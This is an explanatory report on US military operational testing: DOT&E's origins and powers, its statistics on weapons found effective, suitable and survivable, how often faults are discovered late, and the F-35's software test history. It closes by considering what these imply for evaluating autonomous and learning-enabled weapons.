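# What Military Operational Testing Shows About Evaluating Autonomous AI Weapons

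## What is operational testing, and who carries it out?

Operational testing is the trial of a new weapon or military system by the kind of troops who will use it, in conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage. In the United States the armed services run these trials themselves. Since 1983 a civilian office in the Pentagon, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has approved their plans, judged their results and told Congress whether the equipment works. It covers tanks, aircraft carriers, missiles and the Army's payroll software. The armed forces now want weapons that can choose their own targets, and software that learned its behaviour from examples. Those will also have to be judged, and the office has four decades of experience with earlier kinds of complicated machine.

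### Two kinds of test

In an operational test, users try out the finished system. Section 139 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to find out whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". A developmental test checks whether a design meets its specification. According to GAO, the audit agency of Congress, the organisation that develops a weapon normally runs or manages its developmental tests, while separate bodies in each service are responsible for operational tests.

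An invented example shows how a system can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Suppose the Army orders a portable detector that warns a platoon of small drones. The contract requires it to detect a drone three kilometres away on 95 passes out of 100. The maker's engineers stand it on a tripod in the desert, fly a drone at it on a clear morning, and count 97 detections, so it passes. Months later, a platoon with a week's training carries six of the detectors through wet woodland for four days. The trees block the signal. Every crow sets off the alarm, so by the second night the soldiers have switched it off. The batteries last five hours, as the contract specified, but the soldiers can't recharge them in the woods. When the testers, playing the enemy, send drones over, the platoon gets no warning.

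The detector met its specification without anyone cheating, but the specification was a guess, written years earlier, about what would matter in the field.

The current rules are meant to close that gap by listing what a realistic trial needs. Under the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), trained operators must use equipment that represents what the factory will deliver. They must test it in the full range of natural conditions it will meet, including extremes, against the threats that intelligence agencies expect, and alongside the other systems a real unit would have. No operational test can be fully realistic, because safety rules forbid some manoeuvres, ranges are too small for some weapons, and the owners of some networks will not let testers attack them, so the testing office has to judge the quality of the test as well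 as the weapon.

The two kinds of test also overlap more than their definitions suggest. Under the 2024 rules, testers are to reuse data from contractors' and developmental trials where they can, and use the dedicated operational test for questions those data have not settled. By law, however, an assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count as the operational test that a major weapon needs before full production.

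### Why Congress created the office

Accounts of the testing office's origins usually start with the M16 rifle. In Vietnam, American soldiers found that their new M16s jammed in firefights, and some of them died as a result. The Army had changed the gunpowder in the cartridges after the rifle's design was settled, and the new powder fouled the mechanism. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives the M16 as one origin of the office and the embarrassing trials of the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun as another. The gun's test problems were on record before Congress passed the law creating the office, but the Pentagon cancelled the gun afterward, in 1985, so the cancellation cannot have prompted the law.

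The rifle was an old scandal by 1983, though the journalist James Fallows had revived it in the *Atlantic* two years earlier. The evidence that auditors gave the Senate that summer concerned newer weapons. Frank Conahan (1983), in *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation*, testified for GAO that decision-makers had been pushing weapons into production regardless of the test results. In 1982 the Navy's own operational testers had recommended against approving the F/A-18 for service as an attack aircraft, partly because its range was too short. The Navy recommended full production anyway, saying it had fixed the problems or would. The Air Force approved a new set of B-52 bomber electronics for production in July 1979 and began operational testing eleven months later. The testers had too few devices to imitate enemy radars, and some of those malfunctioned. This shortage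 extended across the services, which as of 1981 could simulate 27 per cent of the radars on enemy interceptor aircraft and none of the enemy's airborne jammers.

The common complaint that the services graded their own weapons was nearly right. Each service already had a test organisation separate from its developers, and Conahan thought that testing had improved since the early 1970s. But the results went to the leaders of the service that wanted the weapon, who could overrule the testers, and Congress often did not learn of the results. The Pentagon's data sheets for legislators left out the F/A-18's short range and overstated the accuracy of the conventional Tomahawk missile. They also omitted the Sergeant York's susceptibility to electronic noise, which the Army's testers had identified.

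Senator William Roth, opening the same hearing, blamed the problem on incentives. In his statement, reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019), he said that contractors want to reach production quickly and that officers and officials have their reputations at stake. He did not think the hurry was all bad, "as long as we have an independent check". GAO backed the bill, but Conahan called a new director only "one way to accomplish the job" and suggested that the existing test agencies could report directly to the Secretary of Defense instead.

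Congress chose the director despite strong objections from the Pentagon's leaders and the defence industry, as Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* recounts. The Senate, then under Republican control, voted 91 to 5 for the measure, according to POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits*. It became section 1211 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 98-94* (1983), dated 24 September, and took effect on 1 November.

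### Who does what

The service test agencies still run the trials. They plan the test in detail, supply the troops, stage the enemy and collect the data. The money comes from the budget of the weapon under test. For major programmes, the manufacturer's employees are not allowed to take part unless the military also plans to have them operate or maintain the system in war.

The testing office supervises operational tests. Its director is a civilian appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate. The director can speak to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. The law keeps the director independent of the officials who buy weapons and limits the director's role in developmental tests to giving advice. The office can send observers to any operational test and see any record it thinks it needs.

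The testing office has its strongest power before a trial starts. Under section 4171 of the U.S. Code, no operational test of a major programme may begin until the director has approved the plan in writing, including its funding. The director also decides how many copies of the weapon the programme must buy for testing. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), a review based on 13 weapon programmes, gives an example of the office's influence. When the Army was preparing to test the Longbow version of its Apache helicopter, the office insisted that a company flying the older Apache go through the same exercises. The comparison allowed the Army to show that the new model was roughly eight times as survivable and had no friendly-fire incidents, against 34 for the old one.

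The office rarely rejects a test plan outright. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it approved 87 individual test plans and turned down one, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The office often attaches conditions to an approval, such as requiring the service to test a capability the plan had left out.

After the trial, the director must report on whether the test was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The director sends the report to the Secretary and to the defence committees of Congress "in precisely the same form and with precisely the same content". The Secretary may comment on the report but not edit it. This provision addresses the complaint about the data sheets.

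The director's report matters because it comes before the Pentagon spends most of the money on a new weapon. The Pentagon normally buys small numbers at first, a stage called low-rate initial production, and then moves to full-rate production, where most of the spending occurs. Section 4171 forbids that move until the initial operational test is complete and Congress has the report.

The law does not require the report to be favourable. The Secretary may buy a weapon that the report finds useless, and the office cannot veto the purchase. GAO said in 1997 that the office can lower the risk that a weapon reaches full production without adequate testing, but cannot ensure that only proven weapons get there. A service can also put a weapon into use before the production decision, and the director must then report as soon as practicable. The office can delay a bad test and make sure that Congress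 has its finding when a bad weapon is bought.

Even the testing office's power to approve test plans now has a large exception. In December 2025 Congress ordered an alternative route for programmes that the Secretary selects and for software programmes that begin after the law's date. The text appears in the notes to PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*. These programmes do not need the initial operational test that section 4171 otherwise requires, and the testing office cannot require advance approval of their test plans. The office still has full access to the raw data from those it oversees and must evaluate them throughout their lives. Because much military AI is software, this exception may come to matter more than the usual rule.

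The office supervises operational and live fire testing for programmes on its oversight list. (A live fire test shoots real munitions at a system, or from it, to measure the damage.) A programme can be listed because it costs enough, is of strong interest to Congress or the Pentagon's leaders, or provides a critical combat capability. The list had 173 systems at the end of September 2025, four months after Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut by more than half. Systems that are not on the list receive only their own service's testing.

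### What the verdicts mean

The office's reports use three terms with fixed meanings. A system is operationally effective if representative troops can accomplish their mission with it in the conditions they should expect, including the presence of an enemy. It is operationally suitable if a unit can keep it in service, which requires it to be sufficiently reliable, available when needed, maintainable, safe and usable. It is survivable if it can keep working, or at least protect its crew, under physical, electronic or cyber attack. The official definition of effectiveness that GAO quoted in 1997 took survivability into account, but the office now reports on it separately.

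These verdicts can differ. A missile that starts only one day in three, but hits every target when it does, may be effective but is not suitable. Each verdict is about the unit equipped with the system, so poor training or a confusing screen can lead to a poor verdict even when all the system's parts work.

The office judges a test adequate if it produced enough realistic data to support a verdict. A finding of "not effective" after an adequate test is evidence against the weapon, whereas an inadequate test doesn't establish whether the weapon is effective. The office may also call a test partly adequate or a system partly effective. When it has too little data for a verdict, it comments on progress instead.

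The annual report devotes an entry to each programme, from about two pages for an armoured vehicle to seven for the F-35 fighter. A typical entry describes the system and its mission, gives the programme's status, assesses test adequacy, effectiveness, suitability and survivability, and then makes recommendations. An entry for the imaginary drone detector might read as follows. The test was partly adequate, because the Army did not allow a cyber attack on the device. The platoon was partly effective with it, getting good warning on open ground and almost none under trees. The detector's false alarms and batteries made it unsuitable. There was no verdict on cyber survivability, for lack of data. The Army should reduce the false alarms, find a better power supply, and repeat the woodland trial with a cyber attack included.

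### Autonomous weapons and learning-enabled systems

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. In a learning-enabled system, some of the behaviour comes from a model trained on data instead of from rules that engineers wrote. A system can be one without being the other, though people often conflate them as "AI weapons".

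A system can be autonomous, learning-enabled or both. Warships have long carried rapid-fire guns for shooting down incoming missiles. In automatic mode, such a gun searches the sky with radar, identifies threats by their speed and course, and fires at them. It is an autonomous weapon, even though engineers can write all its rules by hand. A program that has learned from thousands of labelled pictures to draw a box around anything it recognises as a tank in drone video is learning-enabled. It is not an autonomous weapon, because an analyst looks at the boxes and decides what to do about them. The drone detector would also be learning-enabled if its maker had trained it on recordings of drones and crows. An attack drone that uses a trained model to find tanks and strikes them without human approval is both autonomous and learning-enabled.

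Autonomy and learning create different problems for a tester. The 1983 definition of an operational test centres on a "typical military user", and with most weapons that user also catches some of the machine's mistakes. An autonomous weapon makes the last decision without the user, so the trial has to show that the machine can be trusted to make it. With a learning-enabled system the problem starts earlier, because no engineer wrote down the rule it uses to tell a tank from a tractor, and the tester therefore has no such rule to check.

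## How often do independent tests find that a system falls short?

Independent tests find that a system falls short about half the time. Between fiscal 2016 and fiscal 2024, the testing office ruled on the effectiveness of 167 systems and found 89 of them, or 53 per cent, fully effective. In fiscal 2025 it found 4 of 11 fully effective. These figures cover only systems that reached a realistic trial and produced enough data for a ruling, and they don't account for faults that the trials missed.

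### The verdicts since 2016

The table compares DOT&E's newest figures, published in March 2026, with those for the previous nine years. For the earlier period, the numbers of partial and negative verdicts are the sums of the 2024 counts and the 2016 to 2023 counts in DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2024.

| Verdict sought | Fiscal years | Yes | Partly | No | Systems judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
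| Effective | 2016–24 | 89 | 51 | 27 | 167 |
| Effective | 2025 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Suitable | 2016–24 | 77 | 24 | 58 | 159 |
| Suitable | 2025 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| Survivable | 2016–24 | 40 | 35 | 57 | 132 |
| Survivable | 2025 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 12 |

Few systems fail outright at their mission. In the earlier period, 27 of 167 systems (16 per cent) were rated not effective, while 51 could do part of their mission or do it in some conditions. The failure rate was higher for suitability, at 36 per cent, commonly because hardware or software broke down too often. It was highest for survivability, at 43 per cent, and the office attributes most of those failures to cyber weaknesses. The office publishes the three counts separately, so they don't show how many systems failed on all three.

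DOT&E can judge a system not effective because of a narrow failing. Its *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2022 mentions a system that received this verdict because it performed badly at night. Systems that the office judges effective can also have problems. That year it found 11 of 15 systems effective but recorded at least one problem with effectiveness in all 15.

The office finds the same problems each year. Its lists of common problems for fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025 are worded identically: immature software, poor reliability, unavailable or incompatible networks, weakness against cyber attack, poor performance across the full range of threats and environments, equipment that is hard to use, and insufficient training and manuals. The lists don't include counts, so software may not be the most common problem even though it comes first. Many of the problems involve how a system works with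 the people, equipment and networks around it. In fiscal 2022, one tracked vehicle could not share target information with the infantry's target designators, and ten of the 13 systems with a suitability verdict were in some way badly matched to their users.

The office also judges whether the tests themselves are adequate. In fiscal 2025 it rated 16 of 26 adequate, 6 partly adequate and 4 inadequate. The adequate share has stayed between 57 and 75 per cent since fiscal 2016, and DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2023 reported 24 adequate tests out of 34. Some services had fielded systems before any operational test. In other cases, the tested version differed from the one troops would get, the simulations were not good enough, or the range could not reproduce realistic conditions.

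The services don't always accept DOT&E's assessments. In a reply in DOT&E's *Service Secretary Comments* for fiscal 2023, the Army insisted that a trial it had run in October 2022 was sufficient to support an evaluation of effectiveness, suitability and survivability. Whether a test is adequate is a professional judgement, and the services and DOT&E have different reasons to want more or less evidence.

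The office lacked the data for at least one of the three verdicts in 10 of its 28 evaluation reports for fiscal 2025. In eight reports, it left out a verdict because an earlier report had covered it or because it was outside the scope of the evaluation.

### Could the fall in fiscal 2025 be chance?

The fall from 53 to 36 per cent may not mean much, because the second figure covers only 11 systems and one different verdict would change it by nine points.

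A confidence interval helps show how much of the fall could be due to chance. Suppose the Pentagon's weapons development produces effective systems at a fixed underlying rate, and the 11 systems are independent draws from it. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the usual textbook formula, then gives the range of underlying rates consistent with the result. Here *p* is the observed share (4/11, or 0.3636), *n* is 11, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence.

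Centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = (0.3636 + 0.1746) / 1.3492 = 0.399

Half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 1.96 × 0.1702 / 1.3492 = 0.247

The interval runs from about 15 to 65 per cent, and the old rate of 53 per cent is well within it. Even if that rate had not changed, four or fewer systems in a batch of 11 would be effective about one year in five. The yearly share of effective systems had already varied between 43 and 73 per cent from fiscal 2016 to fiscal 2022.

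The drop in suitability, from 48 to 23 per cent, is harder to attribute to chance. Its interval runs from 8 to 50 per cent, which barely includes the old rate, and if that rate still held, three or fewer successes in 13 would occur about 6 per cent of the time. But anyone who checks three measures every year can expect a result that unusual every few years. Survivability rose from 30 to 50 per cent, with an interval from 25 to 75. A critic who reads the effectiveness figure as a decline in quality should also read the survivability figure as an improvement, but the evidence for either is thin.

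The nine-year figure is much more precise. By the same method, 89 of 167 gives an interval from 46 to 61 per cent. But all these intervals allow for chance alone, and they are valid only if the systems judged are a representative sample of the systems bought.

### Faults that turned up late

A verdict on a system doesn't show whether its problems were first found in the operational test or were already known. For six years DOT&E kept a tally that helps distinguish the two. Congress had complained that operational tests kept turning up faults that developmental tests should have caught, and DOT&E began naming the affected systems in its report for fiscal 2011. It listed 17 systems with serious faults that should have been found earlier, and 23 more with problems in early testing that could make them fail later. DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* for fiscal 2012 named 17 systems with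 faults that should have been found earlier, including some from the previous year's list.

The office changed its method several times. For fiscal 2013, DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* sorted 44 programmes by when their problems appeared, and found 12 whose problems had surfaced only in operational testing. From fiscal 2014 the office also counted the tests that went well, so a rate can be calculated. The figures below come from the chapters of the same name for fiscal 2014, 2015 and 2016. A "serious" problem is one bad enough to count against the system in the director's verdict.

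| Fiscal year | What the office counted | Total | No serious problem | Serious problem | Serious problem not known before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Programmes | 48 | 15 | 33 | 18 |
| 2015 | Tests | 75 | 27 | 48 | 29 |
| 2016 | Tests | 83 | 25 | 58 | 30 |

Each year, between 36 and 39 per cent of the programmes or tests revealed a serious new problem. That is a high rate for tests done at the end of development, when the engineers believe or hope they have finished.

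The fiscal 2016 chapter also counted individual problems. Testers recorded 179 serious ones, of which the programmes already knew about 130. The office thought developmental testing should have found 35 of the 49 new problems, because they did not need a realistic environment to appear. By its reckoning, the other 14, or 8 per cent of all 179, took an operational test to discover. Two years earlier, 11 of 27 new problems needed an operational test, excluding cyber weaknesses. Tests of 33 programmes in fiscal 2012 and 2013 exposed more than 400 cyber vulnerabilities, about 90 per cent of which could have been found and corrected sooner.

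The faults that did need an operational test to find tend to appear when a system is used with ordinary equipment or by ordinary people. A jamming system for the F/A-18 disrupted cabin pressure in the fleet's aircraft. Developmental tests had missed the problem because they used modified aircraft without fully representative hardware. Highly skilled operators detected test torpedoes well in developmental tests of a Navy sonar, but typical fleet sailors could not detect them well enough to meet the standard.

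Software faults often survived because developmental tests covered the right function but were too easy. The Army's system for combining intelligence reports, tested in 2012, had targeting software that used a target's first known location instead of its last. The algorithm had passed developmental testing, which was not demanding enough to expose the mistake. In a submarine sonar, a coding error made the active mode almost useless for detecting ships in waters with strong echoes. Early tests in easier conditions had missed it.

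The sonar case also shows how loosely the office could count discoveries. The error was found a few hours before the operational test began, and the test went ahead without the active mode, which contained the fault. The office still listed the error among the discoveries of operational testing. The test itself did not find it, though the approaching test arguably forced the discovery.

### Why known faults reach the test

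Programmes already knew of 130 of the 179 problems when they went into the test, for several reasons. Sometimes they had a repair that had not reached every copy of the system, or planned one for a later version. Sometimes they thought the repair had worked, and sometimes they went ahead despite the problem. In about the two years after a 2009 reform law, the Pentagon's developmental testing office reviewed seven programmes and advised four not to begin their operational tests. All four began, and six of the seven programmes then ran into serious problems.

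The next year the same office advised against two of twelve tests, and both of those also went ahead. An Army radio performed as badly as predicted. The Gray Eagle drone did well, and its test showed that the Army had based the drone's reliability requirement on mistaken assumptions. The forecasts were useful but fallible, which is a reason to hold the test anyway, though perhaps not so early.

Confirming a known fault has some value in itself. Contractors' trials of a system that defends Navy ships had shown problems that nobody treated as urgent. An operational test then showed that these problems could make the ship miss an incoming cruise missile. It's hard to know how to count this in a tally of discoveries, because the test revealed how serious the already known problems were.

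Finding a fault also doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed. The office followed up on the 45 programmes whose operational tests had revealed serious problems in fiscal 2015. A year later, six had fixed everything and confirmed the repairs in an operational test. Another 21 had made some or all of their repairs, but further tests had found new problems or the old ones again. Ten were being tested or had more tests planned. The remaining eight planned no repairs, or no tests of them within two years. A year is a short time in weapons development, so the low number of complete repairs is less damning than it looks, but the lack of plans at those eight programmes is harder to excuse.

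### The faults nobody counted

Judging whether operational testing is good at catching faults also requires knowing how many faults the testers missed, which these tallies don't show.

| | Testers reported a fault | Testers reported none |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault present** | Caught: 179 serious problems in fiscal 2016 | Missed: no count |
| **No fault present** | False alarm: no count | Correct all-clear: no separate count |

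The catch rate is the number of serious faults caught divided by the total in the top row. Testers caught 179 in fiscal 2016, so their catch rate was about 90 per cent if they missed 20 and 50 per cent if they missed 179. The tally is consistent with both rates, and with much lower ones.

The 25 tests that year with no serious problem belong in the right-hand column, but we can't tell which row each belongs in. The office acknowledged this difficulty in a note to its fiscal 2014 chapter. If a programme had shown no serious problem before its operational test, the office wrote, development might be going well, or the testing "might not have been sufficiently stressing to surface any problems".

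The adequacy verdicts hint at where tests are likely to have missed faults, but they can't be used to estimate how many. A test that leaves out an environment or a threat cannot find the faults that appear only there, and about a third of tests fall short of fully adequate. Even adequate tests have gaps. In fiscal 2022 the office noted at least one limitation in 27 of 28 reports, most often in the cyber testing. For example, some teams had run out of time or had not tried every route an attacker might take.

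The natural way to fill the empty cell would be to follow each system into service and count the serious faults that its users discover. The yearly chapters tracked repairs to faults that testers had already reported, but did not count the faults that testing had missed. The office does sometimes mention missed faults. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal 2021 observed that the F-35 programme had built and fielded aircraft before finishing operational testing, and that testers and users were still discovering significant problems, some of them in the field. Even a careful count would be too low in peacetime. If a missile goes astray only when an enemy jams it in a particular way, users may not discover the fault until a war.

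The tallies also don't account for false alarms, because they treat every problem the office reported as real. A service that disputes a finding may be right, and testers can fail a sound weapon by making the trial too harsh. The office had some interest in the result, since it was measuring the value of its own work and stated in the fiscal 2014 chapter that the figures showed operational testing was necessary. A count by someone else would therefore be useful too. The office's counts aren't wrong just because it had an interest, and most of the individual cases include enough technical detail for the programme to challenge them.

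### Which systems get a verdict

The systems behind the verdicts come from the oversight list, which leans towards large and prominent programmes, so they aren't a random sample of what the Pentagon buys. Big programmes tend to be complicated, which should give testers more problems to find, but they also have more money for early testing, which should catch some of those problems first. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so nobody can safely apply the 53 per cent figure to the small, cheap systems outside the list.

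The sample also changed, from 265 systems on the list in September 2024 to 173 a year later. Any difference in results between fiscal 2025 and earlier years could therefore reflect a change in the weapons, or the changes in which weapons the office watches and how many staff it has.

The list includes especially few programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, the fast procurement route. In February 2026 it covered 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). For fiscal 2024 the office tried to review the test strategies of all 97 programmes then on the route. It reviewed 45 and judged 8 inappropriate, mostly for lack of testing resources. The other 52 were unfinished, or the services did not make them available. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the reorganisation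 that shrank the office. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported the auditors' warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", which would all count as missed faults.

The figures also depend on when, and whether, programmes are tested. A service that expects a bad result can postpone the test while it makes repairs. Four of the 15 programmes that did well in fiscal 2014 had done this, which is good engineering but improves the figures. That year the office also suggested that three programmes, including the F-35, skip planned operational tests because their known problems would have made the results nearly worthless. A programme that skips a test, or that the Pentagon cancels beforehand, adds no failure to the count.

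In fiscal 2025, 17 of the 28 evaluation reports gave no ruling on effectiveness. The share of all 28 systems that were effective could therefore range from 14 per cent (4 of 28), if none of those 17 was effective, to 75 per cent (21 of 28), if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, and earlier reports had already ruled on some of the 17. Still, this range is wider than the one produced by chance alone, and testing more systems would not narrow it unless those tests also led to rulings.

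Secrecy leaves more gaps in the record. The fiscal 2015 tally omits some classified programmes. Some faults appear in the count without a description. The office reported that problems with an air-to-air missile had halted its operational test in fiscal 2012, and said only that the details were classified. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether an earlier test should have caught the fault or whether the repair worked. The unclassified reports also became harder to find in July 2026, when the office took down its links to them, though POGO has archived copies.

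### What would have happened without the test

Crediting operational testing with a discovery assumes that the fault would otherwise have reached the troops. The office argued in its fiscal 2013 chapter that, without operational tests, the services would have discovered the problems in use and, at worst, in combat. This is very plausible for faults that appear only under realistic conditions. It is less plausible for the 35 problems in fiscal 2016 that a better developmental test would have found, because a programme with no operational test ahead of it might have tested more thoroughly itself.

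Without an independent test ahead, a programme might do less testing of its own. Expecting one gives it a reason to look for faults, and those it repairs beforehand aren't counted as discoveries. Six programmes in the fiscal 2013 tally postponed their operational tests to correct problems found in early trials. In fiscal 2014, eleven programmes had known suitability problems before a main or follow-on operational test, and eight of them had made repairs before the test. Programmes would have made some of these repairs anyway, and the tallies can't separate those from the repairs prompted by the coming test. The tallies could therefore understate the value of operational testing as easily as they overstate it.

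A comparison of similar programmes with and without a compulsory operational test would be more informative than another year of verdicts. The law of December 2025 may create a group without one, since it excuses selected programmes and new software programmes from the usual initial test. But the Secretary will not choose programmes at random, and someone would still have to look equally hard for faults in both groups. If the excused programmes are tested less thoroughly, fewer faults will probably be recorded, whatever the condition of the equipment.

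## What does the F-35's test record show about finding and fixing software faults?

Testers have found serious faults in the F-35 fighter's software year after year, and the Pentagon has kept buying the aircraft while many of those faults remained unresolved. The American services had 812 F-35s by the end of September 2025, according to *F-35 Lightning II* in DOT&E's report for fiscal 2025. The testing office has covered the aircraft in its annual reports for more than a decade, so a reader can follow a single fault from one year to the next. The F-35's problems may not be typical, however, because it is the Pentagon's most expensive weapon and has three services as customers.

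### What the software does

An F-35 carries a radar, cameras and receivers that detect other radars. Its sensor fusion software combines their data into one picture, so the pilot sees one enemy aircraft on the display instead of three separate signals. To identify a signal, the software compares it with mission data files, which describe the radars and weapons the aircraft is likely to meet in a particular region. If the fusion is wrong or the files are out of date, a pilot can fly towards a missile battery that isn't on the display, even when the aircraft has no mechanical faults.

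Another large piece of F-35 software, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), runs on the ground. It records maintenance, manages spare parts and supports flight operations. It also uses the recorded damage and repairs to an aircraft's skin to calculate how visible the aircraft is to radar. Each squadron has its own servers, which exchange data with a national hub and a central system at Lockheed Martin, the main contractor. In its report on the F-35's initial operational test, DOT&E (2024) called ALIS "integral to all F-35 operations, maintenance, supply, and training".

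### The early blocks

The programme issued its first combat software in numbered blocks and was short of time early on. In its fiscal 2013 entry, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, DOT&E found that the schedule for the next version of ALIS had no slack and that keeping the aircraft flying depended on "workarounds unacceptable for combat operations". In February 2014 the programme dropped about 840 test points, or individual checks in flight, from the plan for Block 2B. DOT&E estimated that this shortened testing by roughly four months.

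The programme ended development of Block 2B in May 2015, and the Marine Corps declared its F-35s ready for operations that July. Gilmore (2016), then director of the testing office, told the Senate that both happened "despite many known deficiencies". The formal operational evaluation of Block 2B, which the office had suggested skipping, never took place.

Developers started flight tests of Block 3i three times, in May 2014, September 2014, and March 2015. Block 3i mainly moved the Block 2B software onto new processors, which should have been simple, but that software was still immature. Block 3F was the version intended for the initial operational test. The office's entry for fiscal 2016, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, rated Block 3F's performance up to then as "ineffective" in the scenarios planned for that test.

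POGO's *Pentagon Tester Warns Against F-35 Block Buy*, a summary of the testing office's findings for fiscal 2015, gave 2022 as the earliest date for a final judgement on whether the aircraft was suitable for combat. The judgement came in February 2024.

### The simulator that delayed the verdict

Testers began with cold-weather trials in January 2018 and moved on to the harder missions that December. Schmidt (2024), by then the director, told a House subcommittee that they completed 89 open-air mission trials, 75 live weapon events and 64 simulator trials. The simulator trials were in September 2023, four years after they finished most of the open-air trials.

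The testers needed a simulator because the F-35's main job is to get through dense, modern air defences, which American test ranges don't have. DOT&E explained in its fiscal 2022 entry, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, that the outstanding trials required the latest threat systems, which were not available on open-air ranges.

The two sides also can't fire real missiles at each other, so on the ranges a computer simulated the shots and sent the F-35 pilots artificial warnings of incoming missiles. These warnings could include radar tracks even when the pilot had put the radar on standby, and DOT&E thought they were very probably better than the aircraft could produce in combat. Some results therefore favoured the F-35. Nobody can calculate by how much, because safety rules forbid the live missile shots needed to check the simulation.

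In the Joint Simulation Environment, pilots sit in F-35 cockpits inside domes that show the view outside. A program called "F-35 in a box" simulates the aircraft, and the pilots fly against other pilots in enemy cockpits and against simulated missiles and radars. The test plan assigned 42 per cent of mission trials to the simulator. In 31 of these simulator trials the pilots attacked through defended airspace, in 22 they defended against cruise missiles, and in 11 against piloted aircraft.

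A simulator can easily make an aircraft look better than it is, so the testing office would not approve the trials until the simulator was accredited. Engineers had to check each component of the simulation, then whether the models interacted correctly. They needed recordings from open-air flights for this, because those show what the real aircraft did. The service test agencies then had to accredit the whole simulation, and the head of the F-35 programme had to certify that it was ready.

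In October 2022 the accrediting authority expected 74 per cent of the component packages to pass, and the team had two essential repairs left. The programme certified the simulator in September 2023 with 65 shortfalls against its requirements still unresolved. The figure of 65 comes from a DOT&E passage quoted in Daily Excelsior's *F-35 jet fails to meet basic operating standards in 65 areas*, whose headline wrongly attributes the shortfalls to the aircraft.

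The introduction to DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* explains that the office considered the simulator critical to an adequate test because it allowed scenarios with many threats at once. This reasoning is persuasive, since a test without those scenarios would have left out the main reason for buying a stealth fighter.

Still, the wait made the results less useful. The simulator reproduced version 30R02 of the software, which was in use when the open-air missions began in 2018, but the programme had released version 30R07 to squadrons in May 2022. The office accepted the mismatch because the updates had added few capabilities. The simulated aircraft also never broke down, so the simulator could show how well F-35s fight when all of them are available, but not how often that would happen. In the main open-air attack missions, maintenance problems kept the testers from flying the planned formations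 of four identical aircraft in 13 of 20 trials.

The same problem now affects newer software. The programme doesn't expect the simulator to be accredited for version 30R08 until fiscal 2027, more than five years after that version first flew.

### New versions and old functions

After the original development phase ended in April 2018, the programme planned to release an update every six months to add capabilities and fix faults, an approach taken from commercial "agile" software development. DOT&E found that the programme couldn't keep to six months and that trying to had delayed new capabilities. The programme later allowed 12 months for each update. The table, from DOT&E's entry for fiscal 2025, covers the latest three software versions for the older computers.

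| Version | Test builds planned | Test builds needed | Planned release | Actual release | All planned capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 | Yes |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | March 2023 | Not released by September 2025 | No |

Version 30R07 was on time only because the programme left some of its planned capabilities out.

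New versions often broke functions that had worked before. In February 2024 the operational test team stopped testing version 30R08, citing two faults in the most severe category and general instability. It wrote 17 more fault reports on that version in fiscal 2025, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned capabilities that had worked in earlier versions. Programmes usually guard against this with regression testing, which means repeating old tests after every change, but the office concluded that the F-35 programme was not doing enough of it.

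Part of the reason was a shortage of laboratories and aircraft. The programme had expected simulation to replace some flight tests but made no significant additions to its simulators, so it flew each build, fixed what went wrong and flew again. It had also converted most of its developmental test aircraft to newer computers, so the operational testers flew unfinished builds for the developers. Independent testers found many of these faults, but partly by doing work that belongs in developmental testing, so we can't learn much from the F-35 about which kind of test is better at finding them.

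The programme fixed faults, but new ones kept replacing them. Software problems held up the last missile trial of the initial test until a new build allowed an F-35C to complete it in June 2021. In fiscal 2022, however, DOT&E reported that the number of open deficiencies had not fallen significantly since the original development phase ended.

When the F-35's mission systems become unstable, a pilot may have to reset them in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. ALIS can't record these resets automatically, and pilots seldom enter them by hand because the process is cumbersome. Only Lockheed's field engineers have tools that can identify them. The official reliability figures therefore leave out much of the software's instability, and the initial operational test could not measure its effect.

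The office has asked for automatic recording since at least fiscal 2022. The services had 540 F-35s at the end of that year. Three years later they had 272 more, and the programme still had not provided automatic recording.

### Technology Refresh 3

Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) is a set of new main computers, memory and cockpit displays. The F-35 needs it for many of the improvements in Block 4, the current modernisation effort. The first step was to make existing software run on the new computers, much as the programme had tried to do with Block 3i a decade earlier.

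The testing office warned in its fiscal 2022 entry that the services would start accepting TR-3 aircraft before anyone had tested them operationally. Lockheed planned to deliver the first in July 2023, but the software did not work properly on the new hardware, and the services refused to take the aircraft. Lockheed kept building them and parked them.

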